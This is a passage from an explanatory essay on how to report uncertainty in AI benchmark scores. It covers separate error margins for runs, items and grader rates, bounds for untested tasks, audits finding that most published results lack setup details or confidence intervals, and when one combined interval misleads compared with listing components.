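A good report of the invented score would give the observed 72%, the number of items and runs, and separate margins of ±1.8 points for runs alone and ±5.1 points for runs and items together. It would state the grader's two acceptance rates and how many answers people checked, so that others could reproduce the corrected 72.8%. It would also specify the target domain, explain why 30% of it is missing, and give the bounds of 51% and 81% separately from the random error. Finally, it would list the model version, prompts, tools, limits, and number of failed or excluded runs.

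### How often published results include this information

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic detail about prompts or settings needed to repeat the test. For the median benchmark, the documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields the audit checked.

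For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so sources could rarely be checked against each other. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Random error could explain some of these differences and different settings others, but readers can't tell which without knowing the settings. The audit relies on databases that collect results from many places. These databases may lack some information that the original reports include, so the audit's figures may make those reports look less complete than they are.

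These percentages do not show how often results include confidence intervals. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI in hiring. Of their 28 reports of results on the selected metrics, 21 (75%) gave single values without any measure of variability. Four gave a measure of variability with every result, but only one of the four used confidence intervals. The sample is small and covers only hiring, so the percentage may be quite different for general capability benchmarks. The review also found no standard way to report uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, including uncertainty about missing tasks.

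### One interval or several

A single combined interval is easy to read, and most readers won't combine the components themselves. It also prevents a developer from quoting only the narrowest component. But a combined interval is correct for only one use of the score, because the effect of shared errors depends on the use.

Suppose two models each have the total standard error of 3.1 points from the worked example. They were tested on the same items, and their success rates on those items have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, because most of the item error cancels, and the shared error in the grader's rates nearly cancels when the scores are similar. Someone who knows only the totals would treat the errors as independent and calculate 4.3 points.

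Using only the total standard error of 3.1 points makes the comparison look too uncertain, but it makes one model's average score on ten such benchmarks look too certain. The standard error of that average would be 3.1/√10, or just under 1 point. If the same grader marked all ten benchmarks and people checked it only once, the 1.2-point error in its rates doesn't average out, and the correct standard error is about 1.5 points.

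HadCRUT5 groups errors by how they correlate because its users, like users of benchmark scores, average and compare the data in different ways. A benchmark report can likewise list each random component of the error, identify the other scores that share it, and give one combined interval for a specific claim, such as performance on similar items. The report should give the bounds for missing tasks separately, next to that interval, until someone has tested enough of those tasks to estimate the error.
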